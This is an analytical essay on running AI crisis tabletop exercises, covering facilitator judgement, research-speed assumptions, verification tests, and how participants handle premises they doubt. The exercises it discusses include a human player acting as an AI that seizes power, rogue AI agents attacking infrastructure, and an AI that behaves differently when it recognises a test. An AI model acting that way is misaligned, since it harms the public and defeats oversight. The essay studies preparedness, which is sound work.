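The main limitation, as Adler points out, is that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. He also had only half an hour, far less time than a superintelligence would have. If a round covers three months, each of the 200,000 copies imagined in the notes to *AI 2027*, thinking at 30 times human speed, has the equivalent of seven and a half years, and together they have about 1.5 million years.

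A facilitator can compensate for the gap between the player's ability and the AI's by judging the AI's plans generously. For example, the player announces that the AI persuades the president's advisers, and the facilitator agrees that it does, although nobody has heard a persuasive argument. The other players then learn that they have lost, but not which argument worked or how an adviser could have resisted it. The AI's power also comes to depend on how much the facilitator is willing to grant.

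This makes a victory for the AI more informative than a defeat. If Adler could seize power with a plan that an ordinary person thought up in 30 minutes, a more capable system with the same resources could probably do it too, provided the facilitator had not let the plan succeed too easily. A human victory would have shown only that the players could beat Adler, and a more capable system might have played better.

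However, a person playing the AI has some advantages over it. He can watch the other players' faces and knows how such stories tend to go. He may also give the AI human strengths and weaknesses. A real system might be brilliant at cyberattacks but fail at a simple task that no player would think of getting wrong, and its opponents might be able to exploit this.

### The facilitator's judgement

In the free-form games that preceded Intelligence Rising's technology tree, players could attempt almost anything. Avin and colleagues say the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or understanding of how AI and politics work. Facilitators tried to improve their world models by keeping up with the research. They sometimes used a random number generator to decide outcomes, and they announced the main developments in a "world update" before the next turn.

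One of these updates describes the world in 2035, at the end of a game in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. Unemployment is 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other social programmes keep most people content. The *New York Times* has several sources who say that AGI exists, and they put the chance that it is safe at anywhere between 25% and 75%.

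The three presidents have learned what a newspaper's sources think. A real president in that position could send inspectors, but if the game had continued, a player could only have asked the facilitator. If the facilitator had already decided whether the system was safe, they could have given an answer that was at least consistent with the rest of the game. Otherwise, they would have had to make one up. The player could not have told whether the answer was decided beforehand or invented in response to the question.

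The designers also encouraged players to add details to the world, as long as these fitted what the facilitator had already said. After the game, the facilitator revealed anything still hidden, and players recorded their disagreements with how actions had been resolved. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. But it only works if players notice those problems, and someone who knows a lot about diplomacy but little about AI may not notice when an AI project succeeds too easily.

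### Research speed as a hidden premise

At the start of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the US company and China both have the superhuman coder, and research is accelerating on both sides. The facilitator of such an exercise has to decide how much research speeds up, and that number can determine most of what happens in the rest of the game.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, where one month means the progress researchers would make in a month without the AI's help. The leader now works at m1 times normal speed and the follower at m2 times. After t months, the leader has made m1 × t months of progress and the follower m2 × t, so the lead has become:

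L + (m1 − m2)t

If the leader starts three months ahead and works at five times normal speed while the follower works at twice normal speed, the lead after four months is 3 + (5 − 2) × 4 = 15 months. If both work at the same speed, the lead stays at three months.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 15 months |
| 5 | 4 | 7 months |
| 5 | 5 | 3 months |
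| 5 | 6 | The follower is 1 month ahead |

The players' decisions are the same in every row. But a Chinese team told it is 15 months behind may think the race is lost and consider sabotage or a treaty, while a team told it is three months behind may see no reason to stop competing. If an analyst later reports that the weaker side turned to sabotage, that side may have done so because the facilitator set its speed at two.

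The follower's speed is hard to estimate, even if the follower has stolen the leader's AI. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies and do fewer experiments, which might justify a much lower estimate. But the formula assumes that the follower learns nothing more from the leader, and another theft could suddenly eliminate the lead. It also treats the speeds as constant, although using AI for research should keep increasing them.

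Even the words "three months ahead" can mislead, because players will probably think of calendar months. At five times normal speed, the follower needs only about 18 days to reach the leader's current position. In the example with the 15-month lead, the slower follower would need seven and a half months. An organiser can state the two speeds and the unit of measurement in a couple of lines of the briefing. Players still couldn't test the numbers, but they could say which ones they found implausible, and an analyst would know which decisions depended on them.

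### Facts, knowledge and belief

In a single session, the facts the organisers have stipulated, the information the characters have and the participants' own beliefs can all differ without contradiction. For example, someone who thinks AGI is decades away can play a defence secretary who has been told there is a 60% chance that a company has built it, in a story where the organisers have decided that it has.

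| Situation | What the organisers have settled | What the characters learn | How players can find out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Each team's secret research | Whatever the other teams reveal | Spend an action on espionage |
| AI Futures exercise | The AI's values, by dice | What the AI says and does | Question the person playing it |
| Two Moonshots, turn 2 | A US company has asked the government for support | The company claims to have AGI | Discuss how far to believe it |
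| Robot Insurgency, turn 1 | AI agents carried out the attack | Nobody knows who did it | Question the expert who gives the briefing |
| Robot Insurgency, turn 2 | The same | AI agents did it, for unknown reasons | Question the expert again |

Participants easily confuse the levels. A player who rejects the whole briefing because "AI can't do that" has substituted a personal belief for a stipulated fact. But the same player may properly doubt a fictional company's press release, since a defence secretary would doubt it too. Organisers need to make clear which statements are open to doubt. RAND's two scenarios differ in how they do this.

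### Two Moonshots: a claim that stays a claim

In Two Moonshots, the US company asks for help in the second turn, after intelligence reports of China's AGI programme. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a firm that has crossed a performance threshold and claims that this represents AGI (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In Girven's shorter account, the company claims to have already crossed the threshold.

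This small difference affects what the government would have to verify. If the company may have exaggerated its results, an independent evaluator could repeat the tests. But if everyone accepts the results and disagrees about whether they amount to AGI, repeating the tests wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about the definition. China's programme also rests on a technical claim, that AGI is achievable within twelve months. For that claim there is no system to test, even within the story, so officials could only judge whether the schedule was realistic by looking at China's chips, electricity and researchers.

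Across six runs, participants had to decide how far to believe both claims. Their recommendations also depended on other judgements. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. How much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

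They also discussed what the government could offer AI companies, including capital, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or classified data. Verification is more urgent before sharing classified data than before providing capital or loosening energy regulation, because the government could not take back data that a company had already used to train a model. If the company turned out to be wrong about its system, the government could stop paying it, and extra power stations would still be useful.

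Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage. That is different from checking the company's claim. An evaluator with complete access to the system might establish that it outperforms human researchers but not know how long a rival would need to catch up. That time depends on theft, computing power and the research speeds discussed above.

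The scenario leaves the company's claim unresolved, so participants have to decide under something like the uncertainty that real officials would face. The need for verification recurred as a theme in six runs, but a story built around an unverified claim will lead people to ask for verification, so this is weak evidence that verification matters more than other needs. The specific things participants wanted to verify, and the decisions they thought depended on verification, are more informative.

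### Robot Insurgency: a fact withheld, then confirmed

Robot Insurgency withholds the culprit's identity in the first turn and confirms it in the second. Fifty people, 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts, took part in the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe. The mix in each run ranged from one official among twelve participants to only officials.

Every group spent part of the first turn discussing who was responsible for the attack, because the answer would change its recommendations. Participants said that if China had launched it, it would be an act of war, and the United States would have to act quickly to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants might want China in a broad international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks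 before the AI spread. Participants did not think the government could mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

Some participants in every run therefore recommended investing in faster ways to analyse AI-enabled attacks and trace their source. They also looked for no-regret options, meaning actions worth taking whichever explanation proved true. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The government could take these steps without knowing who attacked, but they have drawbacks. For example, isolating a data centre could cut off hospitals or banks that depend on it.

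RAND obtained these answers because it did not tell the groups in the first briefing that rogue AI was responsible. If it had, they would have had little reason to look for responses that would also work against China.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack the AI agents but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted backups for restoring finance, food and health care systems. One group noticed that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, which everyone's plans relied on. All the groups considered international cooperation vital and said a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help.

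Participants in two runs disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Both groups agreed that the government would need a plan for communicating with the public.

Real officials would be unlikely to get such a definite answer a week after the attack. They would more likely get an assessment with a stated level of confidence, and some of them would disagree with it. The Chinese government would also have to be persuaded that the Americans weren't blaming an AI to hide their own operation. The confirmation removes this difficulty just when participants are counting on China's help, so the exercise probably makes cooperation look easier than it would be.

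RAND had a good reason to confirm the cause, because a group still arguing about the culprit in a two-hour session would have had no time left to discuss how to respond to rogue AI. An intermediate version could confirm the cause to the Americans and tell them that Beijing does not believe it.

### What participants wanted to know

Besides who was responsible, RAND's participants wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. They asked which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down some systems but not others, and what an emergency shutdown would do to the economy. They also asked whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. In the second turn, when the AI did not communicate with them, they wanted an analysis of its motives.

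Officials can answer some of these questions now, outside the exercise, including which robots and control systems operate in the United States, who owns them and whether anyone can turn them off. Participants had so little of this information that they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors instead. They also pointed out that the government would depend on network owners for information about the AI's behaviour, and that private companies have much of the expertise needed to interpret it. These points are among the most useful results of the exercise because they don't depend on whether rogue AI agents are likely.

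Questions about the AI itself are different, because if RAND's team never decided why the agents attacked, there was no motive for participants to discover. Their request for a better understanding of AI psychology is evidence of what officials want, but not of whether anyone could obtain it in a week, or whether "motive" is the right word for what drives such a system. AI-generated threats raise a similar problem in Viral Uplift, a later scenario in the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. The crisis follows the accidental release of a virus created with AI, but participants can't have the virus tested in a laboratory because it exists only in the briefing.

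RAND's team has suggested giving future players of Robot Insurgency a tool that can rapidly analyse and attribute the attack, to see how much it would help. The result would depend on how reliable the organisers made the tool. If it were always right, it would immediately solve the main problem of the first turn, and the exercise would exaggerate the value of any real tool that sometimes attributed attacks to the wrong country.

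### What a test would add

An official can calculate how much a positive result from an imperfect test should change their estimate. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's claim to have AGI is true, and the government has a test that gives a positive result for 90% of systems that are AGI and 20% of those that aren't. Out of 100 such claims, 20 would be true and 80 false. 18 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones would test positive, so after a positive result the official should put the chance at 18 in 34, or about 53%.

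That is still close to even, and might justify only help that the government could later withdraw. A second positive result would raise the chance to about 84%, if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. A single negative result would be more decisive, lowering the chance from 20% to 3%. The test may therefore be most useful for dismissing false claims.

No one can measure these error rates properly until there is an AGI to try the test on, so a real official would also have to estimate them, but would at least have a system to examine. A player who asks for the test gets only the facilitator's answer. "It passed" could mean that the claim is true, that the facilitator wants to keep the story moving, or that a fictional laboratory has made a mistake. Most players will probably assume the first and act as if they were certain.

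A ten-sided die would preserve the uncertainty. Before the session, the organisers decide whether the claim is true. When someone requests the test, the facilitator rolls in secret. The result is positive on a roll of one to nine if the claim is true, and only on a one or a two if it is false. The facilitator then announces the result and the test's error rates, so the players have roughly the information an official would have when they decide what to do.

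Even this leaves out most of what people learn from examining a real system, because a die roll can only select among results that someone in the room has already thought of. An evaluator reading thousands of the AI's answers might notice that it solved the hard problems by finding the solutions online, or that it behaved differently when it appeared to recognise a test.

### Guessing from the exercise itself

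Participants know that somebody organised the exercise, a clue that real officials would lack. A person invited to a session on AGI might reason that the organisers would be unlikely to gather busy people for a false alarm, and conclude that the company in the story is telling the truth.

People also make such inferences in psychology experiments. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let subjects work out what an experiment is about, and argued that these cues help determine how subjects behave. He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave subjects sheet after sheet of numbers to add, and in one version told them to tear up each sheet when they finished it, but they kept going for hours. When asked about it afterwards, they usually attributed a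 purpose to the task, such as testing their endurance.

Officials in an exercise may be less eager to please than Orne's subjects, and the organisers openly tell them to accept the premise. But what participants know about exercises can still bias their judgement of the facts that organisers deliberately leave uncertain. Suppose a participant believes that the company's claim would be true in 80% of exercises of this kind, while the official in the example started at 20%. A positive test result raises her estimate to 95%, compared with 53% for the official. A negative result lowers it to about 33%, compared with 3%. Both calculate correctly, but her recommendation differs because she started from what she knows about exercises.

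Robot Insurgency is especially open to this because it belongs to a series called Day After AGI and its own title identifies the culprit. If participants knew the title or the series name during the first turn, they had a strong hint that neither China nor terrorists were responsible. They still discussed both possibilities. Some may have been unsure, while others may have realised that the first turn was meant to be about uncertainty and acted unsure.

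The most direct remedy is to make the guess unreliable. RAND could write versions of the second turn in which the attacker was China or a terrorist group, choose a version at random for each session, and tell participants beforehand that it does so. The AI Futures Project's exercise already uses dice to set the AI's values. The drawback is that in many sessions RAND would learn nothing about responses to rogue AI.

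Orne's own suggestions are easier to carry out. He recommended asking subjects afterwards what they had thought the experiment was about, and describing the procedure to people who had not taken part to see what they would guess. An organiser could show the invitation and the first briefing to twenty people outside the exercise and ask them who carried out the attack. If eighteen blamed the AI, the organiser would have good reason to doubt that the participants' uncertainty in the first turn was real.

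## How participants act on a premise they doubt

An official who thinks AGI is decades away can spend two hours advising a fictional president about it without changing her mind. People often reason from premises they doubt, as a defence lawyer does when she argues for a client she privately thinks is guilty. In an exercise, it is harder to tell whether participants are reasoning from the premise, because someone who has quietly rejected it can still sound cooperative.

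### Acceptance and belief

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using something as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose to adopt such a policy, but they usually can't make themselves feel that something is true. Organisers can therefore reasonably ask participants to accept that AGI exists, but there would be no point in asking them to believe it.

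According to Cohen, a person who accepts some premises is also committed to what follows from them, whereas someone can believe several things without ever connecting them. If the official accepts that rogue AI agents have spread through the world's computer systems, she can't organise the response by email as if her own network were safe.

Michael Bratman's *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) explains why she isn't contradicting herself. What a person accepts can depend on what they are doing, even though their beliefs at that time do not. Someone planning building work might assume that every cost will come in at the top of the builder's estimate, because running out of money would be much worse than having some left over, but name a lower figure if asked to bet on the final bill. Similarly, the official can take AGI for granted from two o'clock until four, then go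 to a budget meeting and treat it as a remote possibility. Whether those two hours change her beliefs is a separate question that only measurement can answer.

An exercise also needs the group to accept the premise together. Robert Stalnaker, in *Common Ground* (2002), counts something as common ground in a conversation if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. If all twelve participants privately accept the premise but each suspects that the others think it is silly, they may hedge every remark or spend their time defending the premise to people who weren't going to attack it. A facilitator can avoid this by stating the premise aloud at the start, so that everyone hears it and sees the others hear it.

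### Which doubts to give up

The official still has to work out how to reason once she has accepted the premise. She probably doubts AGI for particular reasons, and if AGI exists, at least one of those reasons must be wrong, but the premise seldom specifies which.

Suppose she has two reasons for her doubt. She thinks AGI would need far more computing power than any company has, and she thinks current methods can't produce a system that keeps learning after its training ends. She then reads in a briefing that a company has built AGI. If she decides she was wrong about computing power, she will assume that AGI needs little of it and that a thief could run a copy almost anywhere. If she decides she was wrong about the methods, she can still assume that AGI needs an enormous data centre, which the government could find and switch off. She accepts the premise in both cases but would give the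 president different advice.

Participants who expected AGI all along have the same choice to make, but they are more likely to have a picture of the system already, while a sceptic has to invent one during the briefing. Organisers can help by saying what the system runs on and how it became possible to build, or by asking participants what they assumed. Otherwise, an analyst may mistake a difference in how two participants picture the system for a disagreement about policy.

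### How organisers secure acceptance

Organisers begin to secure acceptance of the premise when they choose whom to invite. Smith and colleagues looked first for current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then for people from agencies that AGI might affect. They added people recommended by invitees or RAND experts, and policymakers who had expressed interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find useful participants, but people who consider the subject a waste of time are unlikely to be on such a list, or to come if invited. The fact that these sessions ran smoothly is therefore weak evidence that a group of committed sceptics would also accept the premise.

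The next step is to tell participants what they are not being asked to believe. Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the AI Futures Project's exercise similarly aims to help players better understand rapid AI development "if it does happen". A participant who thinks it won't happen can accept either aim. But an organiser who promises preparedness and then spends the session arguing that AGI is close is asking participants to believe a prediction after all.

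Roles also help, since a person speaking as the Secretary of Commerce isn't staking her own reputation on AGI. RAND asks participants "to engage in light roleplay of their assigned roles", though in other sessions of the series they draw on their own experience instead. Avin and colleagues ask more of their players, who should deliberately try to bring about a world that suits their role's goals while respecting real-world constraints. Actions should be "realistic but not overly conservative", and as a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of being taken. This gives cautious players permission to do something unusual.

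However, roles can bias participants' judgement. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. They also cite work by Babcock and others showing that role-players interpret the same briefing differently. A sceptic playing the head of an AI laboratory may therefore accept the premise more readily than she would as budget director, and the analyst can't easily tell how much of her advice came from the role.

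Briefings and fictional documents present the premise as something that has already happened, which may make it easier for participants to accept. According to Avin and colleagues, H. A. DeWeerd found that readers tended to reject predictions that didn't match their own, but would accept historical events that they would have dismissed as predictions. An intelligence report dated the morning after an attack reads more like history than a forecast does. In RAND's sessions, an expert also briefs the group in person, and the participants' fictional staffs present them with several courses of action. The easiest thing to discuss is then which one to choose.

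Some organisers cite an outside authority to support their premises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. An official who doubts the premise can at least see that the organisers didn't make up the risks. But a report can support paying attention to a type of risk without supporting the particular crisis in the briefing.

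Organisers can also ask participants to accept a narrower premise. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes, two members of Congress and experts from research institutions and industry broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious economic and security risks, even though timelines were uncertain and the concept of AGI was disputed. They saw the risks as growing with the systems' abilities rather than depending on one milestone. An organiser with a sceptical group could leave out the word "AGI" and say only what the system in the story can do. That would remove the argument about definitions, but it wouldn't satisfy a participant who doubts that any system could do those things.

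Finally, organisers can make time for objections. In RAND's sessions, participants can ask the expert clarifying questions after each briefing. A sceptical engineer could use such a question to object, for example by asking how the agents got into the water system. In some of the early games that led to Intelligence Rising, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to discuss the player's role and the strategic questions that interested them. The designers also stress in every debrief that no one can be sure events will move as fast as they do in the game. By then the players have finished making decisions, so this helps them interpret the game but can't help a doubter during it.

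### Open dispute

Practitioners call it "fighting the scenario" when a participant disputes the premise instead of responding to it. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a catalogue of ways military games fail, lists several ways this can happen. Weuve, Perla and their colleagues worked at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, and at the Naval War College. They drew on their own experience and a book by Perla, and they don't claim their approach is strictly scientific.

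Weuve and colleagues borrow the idea of a "magic circle", the special place and time a game creates, in which players accept its rules. A "spoil-sport" refuses to acknowledge the game. Cheats threaten the circle less, because they break the rules in secret and so still recognise the rules' authority. Few officials are spoil-sports by temperament, but Weuve and colleagues note that the same person can behave differently between games or within one. They also list players who push back because a game doesn't fit their preconceptions, and suspect that this often reflects poor communication between staff and players.

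Players of Intelligence Rising frequently pushed back against the idea that one company could "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection among players' misconceptions. They may be right that some players underestimate how quickly a lead in AI research could grow. But a player might also have good reasons to doubt that a company would keep such a lead, since its government could seize the technology, its staff could leave, or a rival could steal the model. Almost all the games included people who worked on AI or were training to, so the organisers can't attribute the objection to ignorance of the field. The evidence is facilitators' impressions, which don't show how many players objected or why.

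The structure of Intelligence Rising may also have encouraged the dispute. Players of Robot Insurgency learn its premise in a briefing, but in Intelligence Rising a dominant company is one possible result of the rules, and players might reasonably think that a result is open to argument.

Some senior players go further and change the game. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, a talk to wargamers, Downes-Martin (2012) describes watching a retired three-star officer redesign a game while leading one of its teams. This seriously damaged the results for the game's sponsor, a serving four-star officer, and the game director lacked the skill and courage to stop it. Downes-Martin was talking about redesign in general and doesn't say that the officer disbelieved the scenario. But a senior enough official who finds a superhuman AI absurd could do the same by announcing that the group will treat the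 crisis as a Chinese cyberattack.

His remedy is to recruit senior players early instead of just inviting them. The director explains the sponsor's objectives and the design, adopts any good ideas the candidate has, and finds someone else if the candidate won't commit to playing the game as designed. If a senior player later tries to redesign the game, the director asks them to stop. If that fails, the director halts the game, brings in the sponsor and the director's superiors, and tells them that the game's report will have to document the changes and their likely effects.

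Recruiting experts early lets them object while the organisers can still correct the scenario. In an AI exercise, though, those with the firmest objections would decline to take part. The organiser should then report how many candidates declined and why, or readers might take the remaining players' cooperation as a sign that experts find the premise reasonable.

### Silent substitution and empty answers

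A participant may also keep her doubt to herself and respond to an easier problem than the one posed. An official who is told that AI agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories might think of an ordinary computer worm, which follows fixed instructions and stops working once programmers have fixed the flaw it exploits. She recommends patches and backups. Nobody objects, because the suggestions are sensible, and the notetaker records them as a response to rogue AI.

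The advice alone doesn't show whether participants substituted a worm for the intelligent agent. Many participants in Robot Insurgency wanted backup systems, which would be useful against either, so those who fully accepted the premise may have given the same advice as a doubter would. To find out, someone has to ask a question whose answer depends on the premise, such as whether the official would keep the details of the backup plan off every networked computer. That precaution makes sense if the attacker can read the plan and adapt to it.

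Participants can also replace the premise with a different one without doubting it. Predd and colleagues found in Two Moonshots that advice depended on how each person defined AGI. Two people may both accept that a company has AGI while one pictures a tireless office worker and the other a machine that can redesign itself.

Other participants accept the premise but give answers that take no thought, such as "We need better coordination with industry", which fits almost any crisis. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players may stir up trouble, step out of their roles or refuse to engage, and that they tend to get others to join in. Players who feel that their choices don't matter behave in much the same way. RAND's scripted exercises risk making players feel this, because the next briefing is the same whatever the group decides. The two-hour limit and a second turn with a different problem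 presumably help.

Rank and reputation can also lead players to give empty answers. According to the catalogue, players may be unwilling to go against their own organisation's norms, and they often change their behaviour when they think its representatives are watching. An official whose department has publicly dismissed talk of AGI may privately take the possibility seriously, but give vague answers that look just like a sceptic's because she is reluctant to propose a serious plan in front of colleagues.

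Players sometimes depart from the rules without resisting the premise. Avin and colleagues note that some players happily work around the game's research system by proposing new products or founding new organisations. A player who invents an international AI inspectorate takes the premise seriously enough to add to it.

### What surveys show about adjusted scenarios

Economists have a related problem when they ask people what they would pay for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a programme to clean a river. The answers are useful only if respondents base them on the programme the survey describes. In *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (2011), Trudy Ann Cameron, J. R. DeShazo and Erica Johnson examined respondents who assume that a proposed programme would turn out differently for them.

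The researchers used an existing survey about programmes to reduce the risk of illness. Respondents compared programmes that differed in price, in how much they reduced the risk, and in which illness they were meant to prevent and when it would begin. A respondent from a long-lived family might read that an illness would begin at 60 but privately assume that hers would begin at 75. Her choice would then show what she would pay for protection against an illness starting 15 years later than the one described. The researchers asked carefully worded follow-up questions about such beliefs to measure how far each person had departed from the description. They then included these departures in their statistical model and estimated what people would have paid if everyone had taken the scenario as written.

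An example with invented numbers shows how adjustment can distort an estimate. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents accept the description and would pay $20 a month. The other 40 assume they would fall ill later than the survey states, and offer $10. The average is $16, but if the 40 would also have paid $20 for the programme as described, $16 underestimates its value by a fifth. Surveying more people wouldn't remove the error, because some of them would adjust the scenario too. The estimate can also be too high, if people imagine a better programme than the one described.

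The same thing could happen in a tabletop exercise. Suppose twelve advisers must respond to rogue AI agents by either isolating a group of data centres or patching the affected systems while everything stays online. Seven choose patching and five choose isolation. The organiser then asks what they assumed about the agents, and four of those who chose patching say they were thinking of malware that can't adapt. Of the eight who answered the intended question, five chose isolation and three chose patching.

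The organiser shouldn't just discard the other four, because they might be the group's cybersecurity specialists and know the most about patching. It would be better to ask them what they would do if the agents could adapt. Some might still choose patching, and their reasons would be useful.

The survey's correction doesn't transfer to an exercise. Cameron and her colleagues could estimate the effect of people's assumptions because they had many respondents, each making several choices between programmes with different features and prices. A group of twelve produces a few joint recommendations with no common unit, and no statistical model could separate the effect of one person's assumptions from everything else. A health survey also can't be used to infer how many officials would adjust an AI scenario. Respondents know a good deal about their own health and families, so they have grounds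 to replace the survey's account with their own. Most officials have no comparable knowledge of AGI, and might either defer to the briefing or fall back on whatever technology they know best.

Unlike survey respondents, participants in an exercise also hear each other. If someone proposes a patch, a colleague may point out that the agents would rewrite themselves, correcting a switch to a milder premise that would go unnoticed in a survey. But a confident participant can lead the whole group to the milder premise. The practice of asking people what they assumed, separately from what they chose, does carry over from surveys to exercises.

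### Whether to forbid dispute

The usual case for telling participants not to fight the scenario is that time is short. If 13 people argue for 20 minutes about whether AGI is possible, they use up a sixth of a two-hour session and more than four hours of combined time, and they won't settle a question that specialists haven't. Such a debate would also make runs harder to compare, since one group would have discussed the crisis for much longer than another. And people who came prepared to accept the premise may become self-conscious about doing so.

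Robert Rubel, whose essay on misused wargames appears in Weuve and colleagues' catalogue, tells a story that shows the harm a strict rule can do. He helped to run a large game for students at several war colleges, in which a RAND computer simulation decided the results of battles. The players commanding the friendly air forces kept complaining about the outcomes. The staff investigated and found that the program gave those aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Somebody had written that part years earlier, before the aircraft had infrared imaging and their pilots had night-vision goggles. The players were right, and Rubel worried about what decisions people might have based on earlier runs.

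An AI exercise could contain an error of the same kind. Suppose an engineer playing Robot Insurgency objects that each copy of such an agent would need a rack of specialised chips, and so could not run inside a drone or a water pump. If she is right, the agents must be controlling those machines remotely from data centres. Cutting the connections would then stop them, which would change almost all of the group's advice. A facilitator who told her not to fight the scenario would be dismissing one of the most useful comments of the session.

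The engineer's objection is about how the assumed system would work, so it affects the response even for someone who accepts the premise completely. A colleague's remark that AGI won't exist for 30 years is different. It may be true, but it has no bearing on what the government should do if AGI does exist, and the facilitator can fairly ask him to set it aside. A sensible rule for play would therefore allow objections about how the system would work and forbid objections to the premise that it exists. The two can be hard to tell apart when they come quickly, especially for a facilitator who knows more about government than about computers. An expert may also have a single reason for both, if she thinks AGI is far off because the necessary hardware doesn't exist.

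The rule also affects people unequally. A retired general can ignore it, as Downes-Martin's story suggests, but a junior analyst will probably obey it, even though in an AI exercise the analyst may know the technology best.

Players may still stop accepting a premise when organisers silence their objections. Rubel describes another large game in which a shared electronic map sometimes used one symbol for several enemy units, without the players knowing. The overworked staff also left some units on the map after players had destroyed them, although the staff reported the losses by text message. The commanders noticed the mismatch and stopped trusting the map altogether. An explanation at the start might have prevented this. Weuve and colleagues quote Perla's similar point that players accept an unlikely result more willingly if they know the possible outcomes and roughly how likely each is.

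A facilitator can often deal with a technical objection in under a minute by making a ruling, such as "For today, the agents can run on ordinary computers. We'll write down that you doubt it." The engineer knows what to assume, the group can carry on, and the notes contain both the assumption and the reason to question it. But the ruling adds a premise that earlier groups didn't have. Smith and colleagues already made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, so they could have put a ruling like this into the next briefing. They would then have needed to keep track of which groups had received it.

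### Recording doubts without stopping play

Organisers have several other ways to collect objections. Some come from the games described above, and others adapt the survey researchers' follow-up questions.

| Method | When | What it can catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conversation | Before the session | Errors that the organisers can still correct | Three to six hours for 12 players, at 15 to 30 minutes each |
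| Private card | After the opening briefing | How likely each person finds the premise, and why | May draw attention to doubts |
| Objection sheet | During play | Technical problems while people remember them | Nobody answers the objection at the time |
| Facilitator's log | During play | Assumptions the organisers add or change | Misses what participants assume |
| Question about assumptions | After each recommendation | Silent substitution | Takes a few minutes from every turn |
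| Debrief | After play | Disagreements with the story as a whole, including facts hidden until then | Comes too late to affect decisions |

Participants who write down a doubt instead of saying it aloud can record it without making everyone else wonder whether the group still accepts the premise. Writing also makes it easier for a junior person to disagree with a senior one. Anonymous cards would help further, but each needs a code number so that an analyst can match the doubt to the same person's later answers.

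The debrief is the easiest method, and Avin and colleagues already use it. But participants forget, and once they have heard how the game ends, they may revise their account of what they assumed an hour earlier. Weuve and colleagues cite Downes-Martin's estimate that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately. He gives no measurement to support the figure, but it is a reasonable warning against relying on notes of what people said aloud.

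In a two-hour session, the private card and the question about assumptions would probably be worth the time. The card could ask how likely the participant thinks the premise is, and how today's technology would have to change for it to come true. The second answer would show which doubt the participant had set aside to play. After each recommendation, participants could write one sentence on what they had assumed the AI could do. In a two-turn exercise, filling in the card once and writing a sentence each turn would take six minutes if each task took two, less than a third of the time spent on the 20-minute argument about whether AGI is possible.

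## How the premise changes decisions during play

Organisers can ask participants what they assumed about the AI when they gave their advice, but the answers do not show whether a different briefing would have changed that advice. To find out, organisers have to put comparable groups through the same crisis and change one fact. Researchers at Stanford University and the US Naval War College have done this with a cyber weapon and with an AI-enabled weapon. Both are far less powerful than AGI, but players still had to decide how much to rely on a technology they could not test.

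### A weapon nobody could test

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. Some theorists expect a country to strike first if it fears that hackers could disable its nuclear weapons, while others expect the uncertainty to make it cautious. A country might also become reckless because it trusts its own cyber weapons too much.

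The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six. They played at military colleges, universities and a US nuclear weapons laboratory, among other places. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% were nuclear experts.

Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour, "Other State", has seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, Other State invades and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons. The two scenarios took about three hours. For each scenario, teams wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions. No opponent responded, and a team's choices in the first scenario did not affect the second, so every team faced the same events.

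Only two handouts varied between teams. Teams learned from the first whether Our State had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the network that Other State uses to control its nuclear weapons. They learned from the second whether Our State's own network had a similar vulnerability. Each team was randomly assigned the exploit, the vulnerability, both or neither. Teams with the exploit read that it had a "high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last.

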